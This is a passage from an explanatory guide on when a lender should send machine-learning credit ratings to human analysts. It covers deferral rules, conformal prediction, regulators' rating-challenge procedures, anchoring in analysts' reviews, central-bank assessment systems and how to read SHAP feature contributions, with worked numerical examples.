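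Whether a disagreement is worth sending to an analyst can depend heavily on its direction. Suppose a rating that is too high costs the lender five times as much as one that is too low, because a bad loan loses more money than a missed good one. If the model proposes a better grade than the established one, stopping a wrong upgrade saves the lender five times what blocking a right one loses. Review is then worthwhile if at least about 5 per cent of these model ratings are wrong. If the model proposes a worse grade, blocking a right downgrade loses five times what stopping a wrong one saves, so at least about 56 per cent must be wrong. Such a lender has good reason to use a two-notch trigger for upgrades and a wider one for downgrades. The EBA's one-sided limits on overrides also guard more against ratings that are too high.

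Improving analysts' reviews can help more than improving the trigger. If analysts wrongly overrode only 5 per cent of correct ratings and still corrected 60 per cent of wrong ones, the two-notch group would roughly break even, with 4.8 ratings corrected and 4.6 made wrong. Asking for stronger evidence before an override should reduce false overrides, though analysts will probably also miss some errors as a result.

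Estimating *q* is hard because defaults are too rare to provide enough data quickly. The lender must therefore rely mainly on careful second reviews of past cases, and those reviews also contain mistakes.

### Using the model's own confidence

If a model gives reliable probabilities, it can supply an estimate of *q* for each borrower. In 1970, Chow proposed the standard rule for using such an estimate. As *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) explains, the system accepts the most probable answer only when its probability is high enough, and otherwise rejects the case. In credit rating, rejection means sending the case to an analyst.

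With *p* as the probability of the model's chosen grade, the chance of an error is 1 − *p*. Chow's rule sends the case to an analyst if

(1 − p)·L > c

This is the break-even condition for a perfect reviewer, who catches every error and never adds one. If a wrong rating costs €10,000 and a review costs €400, the lender should review any rating whose probability of being right is below 96 per cent. For the reviewers in the earlier example, who correct 60 per cent of wrong ratings but also change 15 per cent of right ratings to wrong ones, the cut-off is about 75 per cent. A lender that applied Chow's rule without allowing for its analysts' mistakes would send them many ratings that review would, on average, make less accurate.

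The rule also depends on calibration. About three-quarters of the ratings the model gives with 75 per cent confidence should be right, and the lender needs to check this on cases the developers did not use for training. For a model trained on agency grades, "right" means only that the model matched the agency.

In its basic form, Chow's rule treats every wrong grade as equally bad. Two borrowers might each have a 60 per cent probability of being BBB-, with the remaining 40 per cent on BBB for the first and on B+, four notches down, for the second. The rule treats them alike, although an analyst's time would be better spent on the second. A lender can fix this by assigning a cost to each possible error and adding up the expected costs.

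Many lenders will find it hard to estimate the cost of a wrong rating. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes another approach, which sets a minimum share of cases that the model must decide and looks for the best results within that limit. A lender with 440 hours can review 110 of its 1,000 ratings, so the model must decide the other 89 per cent. The lender would send an analyst the 110 cases with the highest expected cost of error. This controls the workload, but it doesn't show whether reviewing the 110th case does any good.

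### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible grades instead of one grade, and guarantees how often such sets contain the right one. To build sets with 90 per cent coverage, a lender would:

1. Set aside past cases that the developers did not use to train the model, say 99 of them.
2. Give each case a score equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct grade. A high score means that the model did badly on that case.
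3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, as the cut-off. With 99 cases, this is the 90th score.
4. For a new borrower, include every grade whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the 90th score is 0.85, the set includes every grade with a probability of at least 15 per cent. If the model assigns a company 45 per cent for BBB-, 30 per cent for BB+, 16 per cent for BBB and 7 per cent for BB, the company's set is BBB, BBB- and BB+.

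A lender could send the company to an analyst because this set contains grades on both sides of the investment-grade line, or it could review the company only if the established rating lies outside the set. If the established rating were BBB, the one-notch gap would be well within the model's usual error, but the gap from A- would not be.

The guarantee holds even for a poor model, although a poor model produces large sets. It requires new borrowers to come from the same population as the past cases, so it can fail in a recession that those cases do not include. It is also an average over all borrowers, which is a serious weakness when defaults are rare. A method that puts only "survives" in every set can then meet the 90 per cent target and miss every default.

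Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, measured this weakness on 15 public data sets, including credit, fraud and medical data. Each data set had two possible outcomes, one rarer than the other. With a 90 per cent target, the prediction sets contained the rarer outcome in only 30.5 per cent of the cases where it occurred. Calculating a separate cut-off for each outcome raised this to 92.2 per cent.

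The better coverage made many more cases uncertain. Singh and colleagues let the model decide when a set contained exactly one outcome and sent the rest, on average 38 per cent of all cases, to a reviewer. At that rate, the invented lender would need about 1,530 hours of review for its 1,000 ratings. A more cautious version sent 72 per cent to review. The paper reports an average cost of 0.021 per case for this version, where a false alarm costs 1, but with so many reviews the average can be that low only if a review costs almost nothing.

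The most relevant test for lending used data on 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, 22 per cent of whom defaulted. Singh and colleagues assumed that a missed default cost ten times as much as a false alarm, and that a review cost half as much as a false alarm. Sending uncertain cases to review reduced expected losses by 13.6 per cent compared with a model that decided every case using a cut-off suited to those costs. This saving is useful but well below the average of 38.6 per cent across the 15 data sets.

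Singh and colleagues used simulated reviewers instead of real analysts. They first simulated reviewers who were always right, then reviewers who made errors at a fixed rate, and found that the savings lasted only while that rate stayed below about 18 per cent. The invented lender's analysts would exceed this limit. After they review the 50 largest gaps, 10 of those ratings (20 per cent) are wrong, because the analysts missed 4 errors and changed 6 correct ratings to wrong ones. The comparison is rough, since the costs differ.

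Researchers also disagree about what to do when no outcome qualifies for the set. Singh and colleagues treat an empty set as a sign of an unusual case and send it to a reviewer. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), which applies the method to predicting violations, adds the most likely outcome so that no set is empty. With only two outcomes, an empty set means only that the model's probability fell in the middle. Prediction sets cannot replace a check for unusual inputs, because a very unusual company with a predicted 99 per cent chance of survival would still get a one-outcome set and pass without review.

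It is also unclear how much the sets help the analyst who receives the case. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the sets' value for human decisions "remains elusive", because a coverage guarantee has no clear connection to the decision maker's goals. An analyst with a set of BBB, BBB- and BB+ still has to choose a grade, and the 90 per cent guarantee does not give the probability of each grade for this company.

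### Training a model to defer

Chow's rule and conformal prediction measure how uncertain the model is, but the lender wants to know whether an analyst would do better, and an analyst may not do better on every case where the model is uncertain. Suppose the model is uncertain about both shipping companies and young biotechnology firms. If the lender's analysts know shipping well but can only guess about biotechnology, the lender should send them the shipping companies and find another way to handle the biotechnology firms.

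Learning to defer builds this comparison into training. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits Madras and colleagues (2018) with framing deferral as a way to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of people and models, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) with methods for training the two parts of such a system together. One part predicts the answer, and the other assigns each case to the model or a person. The training algorithm counts the model's error on cases the model keeps, and the person's error plus any cost of their time on cases it passes on. The system therefore learns to pass on the cases where people do better by enough to cover that cost.

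The total number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly because it changes in jumps as the algorithm adjusts the model's weights. As *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) explains, these methods minimise a smoother substitute, and much of the theory concerns which substitutes lead to the right decisions. Researchers have also extended the methods to several experts, which would suit a bank whose analysts specialise by industry.

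The main obstacle for lenders is a lack of data. To learn where analysts do better than the model, the system needs their decisions on a wide range of cases and the right answers for those cases. A lender that has always used a three-notch trigger has no record of how its analysts judge borrowers with gaps of less than three notches. The right answers are also scarce, because few borrowers default. If the lender uses agency grades as the answers, the system will learn to defer to the analysts whose ratings best match the agency's.

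Learning to defer is easier to start in fraud detection, because banks handle far more card payments than company ratings and soon learn which payments were fraudulent. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) cites FiFAR, a fraud data set that Alves and colleagues (2023) built for learning to defer. For company and government ratings, a simple written trigger is probably better until a lender has years of recorded analyst decisions.

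### How US insurance regulators challenge a rating

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators set common standards, has a written procedure for agency ratings that uses a three-notch threshold. The procedure involves no machine-learning model, but the regulators face a similar problem because a computer assigns a grade automatically and someone has to decide when to question it.

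A bond's NAIC designation affects how much capital the insurer holding it needs. If a recognised agency has rated the bond, the NAIC's system usually converts that rating into a designation without further analysis. According to Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026), more than 152,000 securities got their designations from agency ratings in 2024. The analysts in the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office could not assess that many each year.

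NAIC's *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (2026) sets out nine steps for challenging one of these ratings. In outline:

1. A state regulator or a member of the NAIC's staff identifies a designation that appears to be an unreasonable assessment of the risk.
2. The office's credit committee decides whether it agrees. If it does, it places the security under review.
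3. The office asks the insurers that own the security for information. They have 45 days to reply, and can get another 45.
4. Staff carry out a full analysis and discuss it with the insurers, who may bring in the issuer or the rating agency.
5. The committee decides on its own designation. It can ask for the agency rating's removal only if the two are at least three notches apart.
6. A group of state regulators hears both sides and votes.

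If the regulators vote to remove a rating, another agency's rating can replace it. The committee's designation applies only if there is no such replacement. The office then publishes an anonymous summary, and an insurer can ask to have the removed rating restored in a later year.

The three-notch threshold limits how often regulators interfere with a rating, but it doesn't save the analysts time because it is applied after the full analysis. If a security is rated A-, the case can go forward when the committee concludes that it deserves BBB-, three notches lower, but the agency's rating stays if the committee concludes BBB, two notches lower. In terms of the break-even condition, the threshold reduces false overrides but leaves smaller errors uncorrected.

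The initial decision to look at a security does not depend on a set number of notches. Under the draft procedure in *Revised Amendment to the Purposes and Procedures Manual* (Therriault, Perlman and Kolchinsky, 2024), the committee may consider the staff's own assessment of the security, a comparison with similar securities that other agencies have rated, or whether its yield matches that of securities with the same designation. A bond that pays much more interest than others in its class may be riskier than its rating suggests. A bank could likewise use bond yields as a third source of evidence when the model and the agency agree.

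In April 2024, NCOIL, an organisation of state insurance legislators, posted a 15-step outline of the procedure (NCOIL, 2024). One step was a review by an outside party who would not know what the agency, the insurer or the NAIC's staff had concluded. If the reviewer's result was within one notch of the agency-based designation, the agency's rating would be reinstated. The June draft and the 2026 brief do not include this step.

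The NAIC adopted the procedure on 19 November 2024 and planned to start using it on 1 January 2026. It missed that date because it first had to change its computer systems, as Mayer Brown's *NAIC Financial Condition (E) Committee Approves RBC Changes* (2026) explains. On 8 July 2026, the regulator in charge reported that the basic functions were working, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Financial Condition (E) Committee* (2026). The NAIC expects to use the procedure rarely, for the most serious cases.

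The threshold is a poor guide to how much a disagreement affects capital for some securities. Under the new CLO charges, a three-notch disagreement between AAA and AA- changes the charge on a $10 million slice by $1,200. A one-notch disagreement between BBB- and BB+ is too small to meet the threshold, but it changes the charge by almost $1.2 million.

A fixed threshold can also miss a bias that affects many securities. Swedroe, in *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks*, summarises a June 2026 study by Li, Oh and Ricciardi of bonds that 650 US life insurers held between 2018 and 2025. Some had private ratings, which the agencies disclosed only to the issuer and selected investors. Insurers were about twice as likely to write down these bonds for credit losses within a year as publicly rated bonds of the same grade. The private ratings appear to have understated risk by 2.5 to 3.3 notches. If so,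 many of these bonds would individually pass a three-notch test, even though ratings were too high across the group.

A bank can look for this kind of bias by averaging the gaps between the model's ratings and the established ones, counting gaps above as positive and gaps below as negative. If the model rates half of a group one notch above the established ratings and half one notch below, the average is zero. If it rates nearly all of the group one notch above, a three-notch trigger will flag none of these cases, but the average will be close to one. The bank should then check the table that converts scores into grades, or ask whether the established ratings have become too harsh.

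### Errors that no gap reveals

A gap trigger cannot find a borrower whose model rating and established rating are wrong in the same way. Suppose a company has hidden half its debt. The agency and the model both use its published accounts, and both rate it BBB. A careful investigation would lead to a rating of B, six notches lower, but the model and agency ratings match, so the trigger does not flag the company. This is especially likely with models trained on agency grades, because they reproduce the agency's mistakes.

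Reviewing the largest loans and comparing ratings with bond yields will uncover some of these errors. To estimate how many remain, the lender has to review a random sample of the cases its triggers did not select. With the three-notch and investment-grade triggers, the invented lender leaves 890 ratings unflagged. A 5 per cent sample is about 45 cases and takes 180 hours, which brings the total to 620 hours. That is slightly more than the 600 hours the two-notch trigger takes without a random sample.

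A sample of 45 can reveal a widespread problem but not a rare one. If 5 per cent of the unflagged ratings are wrong, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the sample contains none of them. If the sample contains no wrong ratings, the lender can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 6.5 per cent of the unflagged ratings are wrong, which could still mean more than 50 borrowers. Four years of samples with the same result would bring the limit below 2 per cent, provided the model and the kinds of borrowers stayed much the same.

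Analysts' mistakes matter even more in this sample than among the flagged cases. Suppose 2 of the 45 ratings are wrong. Analysts who catch 60 per cent of errors and wrongly change 15 per cent of correct ratings would catch about one of the two errors and wrongly change six or seven of the other ratings. A lender that counted every change as a corrected error would conclude that about 17 per cent of its unflagged ratings were wrong, when the true figure in the sample was 4 per cent. Before it alters a rating or counts an error, the lender should therefore have a second analyst assess the case without seeing the first analyst's conclusion.

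Each case in the sample represents about 20 unflagged ratings, so one confirmed error suggests about 20 errors among the 890. Because the sample is so small, the true number could be anywhere from 1 to about 100.

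## Getting an independent expert assessment

An analyst who receives an escalated case should record a grade before seeing the model rating. People who have just seen a number tend to give estimates close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If an analyst sees a model rating of BBB- and then also chooses BBB-, the lender cannot tell whether the analyst would have reached that grade alone.

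### Anchoring on a first rating

In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents inspect a house and gave them all the same information about it, except for the asking price. Agents who saw an asking price $18,000 higher valued the house about $7,400 higher, or about 41 per cent of the difference. Few of them named the asking price as a main consideration.

There is evidence of a similar effect in lending. Dougal, Engelberg and colleagues (2015), in *Anchoring on Credit Spreads*, found that the interest rate on a company's new loan depended partly on market conditions at the time of its previous one. If credit spreads had fallen since then, the company paid more than its current condition justified, and if they had risen, it paid less. They considered several explanations and judged anchoring on the old terms the most plausible. Because they studied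 past deals, this is weaker evidence of the cause than an experiment would be. Both studies concern prices, and the effect on rating analysts could be larger or smaller.

Suppose analysts who see the model's rating first move about 40 per cent of the way towards it. A hypothetical company deserves BB (6), but the model rates it A- (11) because half the company's debt is missing from the data. An analyst who has not seen the model's rating records BB, five notches below it. An analyst who has seen it records BBB- (8), which reduces the gap to three notches and makes the company appear to be investment grade.

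Anchoring can also help, because it may move a mistaken analyst towards the model's correct rating. But the lender then loses the main benefit of a second assessment, which is learning how far the analyst and the model disagree.

### How much a second assessment adds

Suppose two assessors rate the same borrower, and each one's error has variance *s*², so that *s* is the typical size of an error in notches. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one assessor's error gives no clue to the other's, and 1 if they always make the same error. The variance of the average of their two grades is

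(s² + s² + 2rs²) / 4 = s²(1 + r) / 2

With *s* = 1.5 notches, averaging two independent assessments reduces the typical error to 1.06 notches. If *r* is 0.8, it falls only to 1.42. For *n* assessors the variance is s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n, which gives these typical errors:

| Correlation between errors | Two assessors | Five assessors | Any number, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 | 0.67 | close to 0 |
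| 0.3 | 1.21 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.06 |
| 0.8 | 1.42 | 1.37 | 1.34 |

Two independent assessors do as well as an unlimited number whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. A lender with money for extra reviews may therefore gain more by making two assessors independent than by adding a third, fourth and fifth.

Correlation between the two assessors' errors also makes their agreement less informative. If each assessment is typically s notches from the right grade and the errors have correlation *r*, the typical gap between the assessments is s√(2(1 − *r*)). When s is 1.5, that gap is 2.12 notches if the errors are independent and 0.95 if *r* is 0.8. With the correlated errors, the assessors are usually within about a notch of each other even though each is typically 1.5 notches from the right grade.

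An independent assessor can be useful without being very accurate. If the model's typical error is 1.5 notches, a simple average with an independent analyst improves on the model as long as the analyst's typical error is below 2.6 notches. With a correlation of 0.8 the limit is about 1.7. (How much weight each grade should get comes under "Deciding to override, confirm or correct the inputs".)

All these figures assume that errors average to zero. If both assessors rate every shipping company a notch too high, their average is also a notch too high, however correlated the rest of their errors are.

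The same arithmetic shows how much anchoring adds to the error. Suppose the analyst's own error would have been independent of the model's and equally large, but the analyst moves 40 per cent of the way to the model rating. The correlation between their errors rises from 0 to about 0.55. A lender that averages the two grades believes it is giving the model half the weight, but the model really gets 70 per cent. Over many borrowers, the typical error of the average rises only from 1.06 to 1.14 notches, but the increase is much larger when the model has made a serious mistake. In the example of the missing debt, the average is 2.5 notches too high if the analyst grades the borrower before seeing the model rating, and 3.5 notches too high if the analyst sees the A- first.

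### Why an agency cannot check a model trained on its ratings

A model trained on Moody's ratings also learns Moody's consistent mistakes. If Moody's always rated airlines too high, its agreement with the model on an airline's rating would be almost no evidence that the rating is right.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agency's typical error is 1.2 notches and the model has learned all of it. The model adds its own error, typically 0.9 notches, because it does not copy the agency perfectly. Its total error is typically 1.5 notches (the square root of 1.2² + 0.9²), and its correlation with the agency's error is 0.8. Averaging the two ratings gives a typical error of 1.28 notches, which is worse than using the agency's rating alone.

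In practice, models learn only part of an agency's error. If one analyst at the agency was careless about one company, thousands of other ratings in the training data will outweigh the mistake, and the model may well rate that company more accurately than the agency did. But to check whether the agency's standards are right, a lender needs evidence from outside the agency's ratings, such as defaults or an analyst's own investigation.

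For a model trained on Moody's ratings, an S&P rating is a better check than another Moody's rating, but it is only partly independent because both agencies read the same published accounts. If the developers trained the model on ratings from all three large agencies, none of the three is an independent check.

### Making the assessment independent

The analyst needs some information that the model did not have. This might include when the company's debts fall due, whether it has used up its credit lines, or what its managers say about orders for next year. Where the analyst and the model need the same fact, the analyst should take it from the original document, because copying it from the model's input sheet would also copy any error there, such as an extra zero in total debt.

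The assessor should also be new to the case, because an analyst who set the established rating last year has a reason to defend it. If the model's inputs include a loan officer's score for management quality, asking the same officer for a second opinion counts that officer's view twice.

Under Basel rules, people who benefit directly from a loan cannot give final approval to its rating. Analysts can still have subtler interests in the outcome, for example if their manager judges them by how often they agree with the model or how quickly they close cases. A lender that wants honest disagreement should avoid both measures.

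To keep the model rating from influencing the first grade, a lender could handle each case as follows:

1. The analyst receives the accounts, loan terms and recent news, without the model rating, its feature contributions or any colleague's grade.
2. The analyst records a grade, the range of grades that would be reasonable, and the facts that mattered most.
3. The software locks this record and then displays the model rating.
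4. The analyst may change the grade, but has to write down which fact or argument justified the change.

The lender keeps the grades an analyst gives before and after seeing the model's rating. If analysts regularly move their grades towards the model's without giving a new reason, the lender has measured anchoring among its staff. But an analyst should lower the grade for a good reason, such as learning from the model's inputs that a company missed two loan payments in March.

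Keeping the process completely blind is hard. Agency ratings are public, so an analyst who follows a company probably knows its established rating, and can then infer something about the model's rating from the fact that the case was sent for review. If a company is rated BBB and analysts receive only cases with gaps of three notches or more, the model's rating must be A or better, or BB or worse. Mixing in the random sample described under "Choosing which disagreements go to an analyst" makes this harder to infer. At the invented lender, 45 of 155 cases would then come from the random sample, and analysts should not know which ones.

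A blind assessment also takes longer than checking a model's result, because the analyst has to build a view of the company from the beginning. The Bank of Italy has chosen the quicker method of having its analysts start from the model's PD. Esposito and colleagues measured a gain in accuracy there in more than 25,000 assessments from 2016 to 2022, so review can help even when analysts see the model's result first, particularly when the economy is under stress. Finding out whether it would help more if they worked blind would require a trial in which some analysts saw the PD and others did not.

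### Central-bank ratings with an expert stage

The Eurosystem (the ECB and the central banks of the euro countries) lends to commercial banks only against adequate collateral. A bank can pledge loans it has made to companies, but someone has to assess those companies, and most small and medium-sized ones have no agency rating. Several central banks therefore built their own credit assessment systems. Four of these are older than the euro, while others followed the sovereign debt crisis (Auria, Bingmer and colleagues, 2021, *Overview of central banks’ in-house credit assessment systems in the euro area*). The ECB's *Eurosystem credit assessment framework (ECAF)* lists seven full systems as of April 2026, in Germany, Greece, Spain, France, Italy, Austria and Portugal.

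A central bank is a fairly independent judge of these loans. The commercial bank gains from a better grade because it can borrow more against the loan. The central bank may lose money if the grade is too high and both the bank and the company fail. But the central bank also wants banks to have enough collateral, especially in a crisis. Auria and colleagues note that some central banks run their rating systems within market operations and others within statistics or another department. Analysts in market operations may work closer to the people who want more collateral, so a central bank has to protect their independence.

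The full systems combine a statistical rating with an expert assessment under common Eurosystem rules. *Central banks’ in-house credit assessment systems* (Levy, Resch and colleagues, 2022) reports that they all use a one-year horizon, recent accounts and credit-register data, and that their experts consider matters such as the risks of the company's industry. The systems differ in their statistical methods, the number of full ratings they produce and whether they use local branches.

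Italy relies on the model for about 99 per cent of companies. Two analysts, and sometimes a rating committee, assess the rest, so no analyst can change a rating alone.

Analysts in the Banque de France's regional branches rate companies, and they can meet managers and learn things that are not in the accounts. This separate information makes their ratings less correlated with a model's. But being closer to the company may also make it more awkward for an analyst to give a harsh grade.

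The German and Austrian central banks share a design, the Common Credit Assessment System, in which analysts review a statistical rating. Sharing a model saves development costs, but any weakness in the model affects ratings in both countries, and comparing the two banks' ratings would not reveal it.

Part of the Eurosystem's rulebook for these systems is not public, and national procedures vary, so a lender that copies the two-stage design has to decide for itself how far analysts may move a rating and who must approve the change. For example, it could let two analysts move a rating by up to two notches if they agree, and send larger changes and any disagreements to a committee.

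### Central-bank ratings without an analyst

Since 1 January 2026, the Eurosystem has been able to accept ratings from purely statistical systems under its general collateral rules. Duarte, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing statistical in-house credit assessment systems (S-ICASs) as an additional source*, report that central banks ran five such systems during the pandemic under temporary rules, and that Italy, Spain, Portugal and Austria still did so in 2025. These four can keep using their systems on the old terms until the Eurosystem finishes assessing them under the new ones. The ECB list of April 2026 did not yet include any statistical system accepted under the general rules.

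The new rules also make these ratings easier for banks to use. According to the ECB's *Orientación (UE) 2026/689 del Banco Central Europeo* (2026), the Spanish text of the amending guideline, a bank no longer has to show an operational need to add a statistical system as its third source of ratings.

With little or no expert assessment, the Eurosystem relies on other safeguards, which Duarte and colleagues describe:

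- The system may rate only small and medium-sized companies, and not those with large exposures.
- The companies must be domestic, with loans recorded in AnaCredit, the euro area's database of bank lending.
- The central bank must follow common requirements on rating methods, including how it considers climate change.
- It must have strong governance, monitor the system in detail and validate it thoroughly.

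The limit on size reduces the damage from any one mistake and restricts the system to borrowers for which validation works best. Suppose a model gives 10,000 small companies a PD of 2 per cent. About 200 should default within a year, and if 300 do, the central bank can see that something is wrong with either the model or the economy. With ten large companies at the same PD, the expected number of defaults is 0.2, so a year without defaults provides almost no evidence about whether the ratings were right. Analysts are therefore most useful for the large borrowers, where mistakes cost the most and are hardest to detect from default data.

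Validation cannot do everything an analyst does. If a small company loses its only customer in May, a model using last year's accounts and payment records may not change the company's rating until it starts paying late. The central bank can tolerate this error because the loan is small and only one company is affected. A weakness that affects every company in an industry is more serious. Duarte and colleagues mention guidelines for sharing statistical systems between central banks, and a shared system could carry such a weakness into several countries.

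An ordinary lender could likewise let the model decide on many small loans, provided that it regularly compares predicted with actual defaults.

### Other sources of a second view

A lender that cannot afford a full blind assessment for every case has cheaper options, most of them less independent:

| Source | Cost | Why its errors may be correlated with others |
|---|---|---|
| Second analyst | High: about four hours a case at the invented lender | Same training, documents and house opinions |
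| Rating committee | Medium to high: several people's time | Members read the same proposal and hear each other |
| Another agency | Low if the rating is public | Same accounts, similar methods |
| Pooled bank estimates | Low once banks share the data | Banks react to the same news |
| Market prices | Low, with daily updates | Investors read agency ratings too |

**Rating committees.** At the large agencies, an analyst usually proposes a rating and a committee votes on it. Five members spending half an hour each on a case take 2.5 hours in total, compared with four hours for a second analyst. But if they have all read the same proposal, their errors may be highly correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the typical error is 1.37 notches for five members, only slightly better than 1.42 for two.

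A lender can improve this with little effort by sending members the case file without the proposed grade and collecting their grades before the meeting. Discussion is still useful afterwards because one member may know something the others don't. If a member points out that a shipping company's contracts all expire in March, for example, the others should change their grades. The lender should keep the initial grades on record so that it can see whether members changed them because of such facts or because the most senior person spoke first.

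**Another agency's rating** is an inexpensive check on governments and large companies, but small companies rarely have one. The agency may also give little weight to a recession that matters to a lender concerned with the next year. Antonio Scalia of the Bank of Italy told *Central Banking* that agencies and the Bank take different perspectives, and thought it important to consider both.

**Pooled bank estimates.** Several banks often lend to the same company, and averaging their PDs should remove some of their individual errors, but not the errors they share. If ten banks each have a typical error of 1.5 notches and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the error of their average is 1.2 notches, compared with 0.47 if the errors were independent. In an Italian credit register with lenders' risk assessments of about 760,000 borrowers, Farroni and Tozzo (2024) found that banks' estimates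 overreact to news. Pooled estimates are therefore probably least reliable just after dramatic news, when a lender is most likely to want them.

A second statistical model has a similar limitation. So does a combined model like the one Columba and colleagues tested, which uses other models' predictions as its inputs. If every model in the combination uses the same accounts and payment records, none of them can detect a fraud that those records conceal.

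**Market prices.** Bond prices reflect the opinions of many investors with money at stake, and they change long before a yearly review. An analyst can use them to estimate a PD, because the extra yield on a bond roughly equals its yearly PD multiplied by the share of their money that investors lose in a default. If a bond pays an extra 1.8 per cent and investors would lose 60 per cent, the implied PD is 3 per cent. But if 0.6 points of the extra yield compensate investors for holding a bond that is hard to sell, the implied PD is only 2 per cent. Even that is likely to be too high, because investors also want to be paid for taking risk.

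Most companies that borrow from banks have no traded bonds. A lender can use the share prices of similar listed companies to estimate how the market would view an unlisted one, but this mainly measures the state of the industry. It would help the lender notice that hotels in general have become riskier, but an analyst would still have to find out whether a particular hotel company can repay its loan.

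## Reading the model's feature contributions

After the analyst has recorded a first grade and seen the model's rating, the lender can show how much each input raised or lowered that rating. Lenders usually compute these amounts, called feature contributions, as SHAP values. An analyst can use them to decide which figures to check first, but not to establish whether the rating is right.

### How SHAP divides a rating among its inputs

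In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players when some of them play better together than apart. SHAP applies his method to a model, with the inputs as the players and the output as the winnings. As *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) sets out, the contributions and a baseline add up to the model's output:

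f(x) = baseline + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d

Here f(x) is the output for borrower x, d is the number of inputs, and φ₁ is the contribution of the first input. The baseline is the model's average output for a reference group of borrowers. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the formula for the contribution of input i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

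- S is a set of inputs that does not include i, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. The sum Σ runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the output to expect if only the inputs in S are known. The software fills in the other inputs from the reference group many times and averages the results.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in that expected output when input i becomes known too.
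- The fraction is a weight. The sign ! means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. If the inputs became known one at a time in random order, the weight is the chance that exactly those in S would come before i.

Suppose an invented model uses only leverage (debt divided by yearly profit) and interest cover (yearly profit divided by interest). For one company it gives these results:

| Inputs known | Expected output |
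|---|---|
| Neither | 9.0 |
| Leverage only | 8.0 |
| Interest cover only | 8.5 |
| Both | 6.5 |

Two inputs have two possible orders, each with a weight of one half. Leverage lowers the output by 1.0 if it comes first (9.0 to 8.0) and by 2.0 if it comes second (8.5 to 6.5), so its contribution is −1.5. Interest cover lowers the output by 0.5 if it comes first and by 1.5 if it comes second, so its contribution is −1.0. Adding both contributions to the starting value of 9.0 gives 6.5, which is the output with both inputs included.

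Separately, the two inputs lower the model's output by 1.0 and 0.5, but together they lower it by 2.5. Weak interest cover lowers the output more when debt is high, and SHAP divides the extra 1.0 equally between the two inputs.

The number of sets doubles with each added input. Nine inputs give 512 sets and 30 give more than a billion, so software often computes only a sample of them. The contributions can then change slightly between calculations.

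An analyst also needs to know what unit the contributions are in. The invented model produces a number on the rating scale, so its contributions are in notches. Many models that predict default produce log-odds instead, and a contribution of +0.7 then doubles the odds of default. That would raise a PD of 1 per cent to 2 per cent, but a PD of 10 per cent to 18 per cent.

### A disputed rating, from first run to correction

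A tractor manufacturer has an established rating of BBB+ (10), and a model with four inputs proposes BB (6). The figures are invented:

| | First run | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Leverage | −1.9 | −0.2 |
| Interest cover | −1.4 | −0.1 |
| Sector | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Size | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Model output | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| Model rating | BB (6) | BBB (9) |

In the first run, the two debt ratios lower the output by 3.3 notches, so the analyst checks them first. The input sheet has debt of €5 billion, yearly interest of €250 million and yearly profit before interest of €1 billion. According to the annual report, €3 billion of the debt belongs to a finance subsidiary, which borrows to lend to farmers who buy the tractors. The profit figure leaves out the subsidiary's income, so the model has compared the whole group's debt with the profit of the tractor business alone.

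The analyst removes the subsidiary's debt and its €150 million of interest. Leverage falls from 5 to 2, and interest cover rises from 4 to 10. The lender runs the model again and gets 8.8, which rounds to 9. The gap to the established rating falls from four notches to one, and both ratings are now investment grade. No override is needed, so the analyst records an input correction.

The analyst should still separately consider the risk that the manufacturer would have to rescue its subsidiary if many farmers stopped paying. The lender should also check its other manufacturers with finance subsidiaries, because the data feed probably contains the same error for them.

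The lender runs the model again because cancelling the leverage contribution, though quicker, would give a rating one notch too low. The result would be 6.0 + 1.9 = 7.9, which rounds to BBB- (8). Cancelling the contribution roughly treats the company's leverage as unknown, when the analyst now knows that it is 2. It also leaves the interest cover wrong, which the same mistake distorted.

The subtraction can fail even as an estimate of the rating without leverage. In the two-input example, cancelling leverage's −1.5 gives 8.0, but the model's expected output with only interest cover known is 8.5. Contributions are averages over different orders of adding the inputs, so when inputs interact, changing one input changes the contributions of others. This is why sector and size have new contributions in the table even though the company's sector and size are the same. Nair, Feng and colleagues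 (2022) write in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* that explaining a loan refusal is straightforward when a model simply adds up the effects of its inputs, but that interactions make it hard even in otherwise linear models.

**Errors with small contributions.** The chart helped here because the mistake made the company look unusual. Suppose instead that the manufacturer's true leverage was 5, but missing debt made it appear to be 2.5, which is average. The leverage contribution would be close to zero, and an analyst who checked only the largest contributions would miss the error. A safer check compares every important input with the figures the analyst used for the first, independent grade.

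### What contributions cannot show

A contribution describes how the model used an input, which may differ from how the input affects the borrower. The manufacturer's size raised its rating by 0.7 notches in the first run, perhaps because large companies in the training data defaulted less often. But the company would not necessarily become safer by buying a struggling competitor. Large companies may be safer because banks lend to them more readily or because only well-run companies grow large, and the contribution would look the same in either case.

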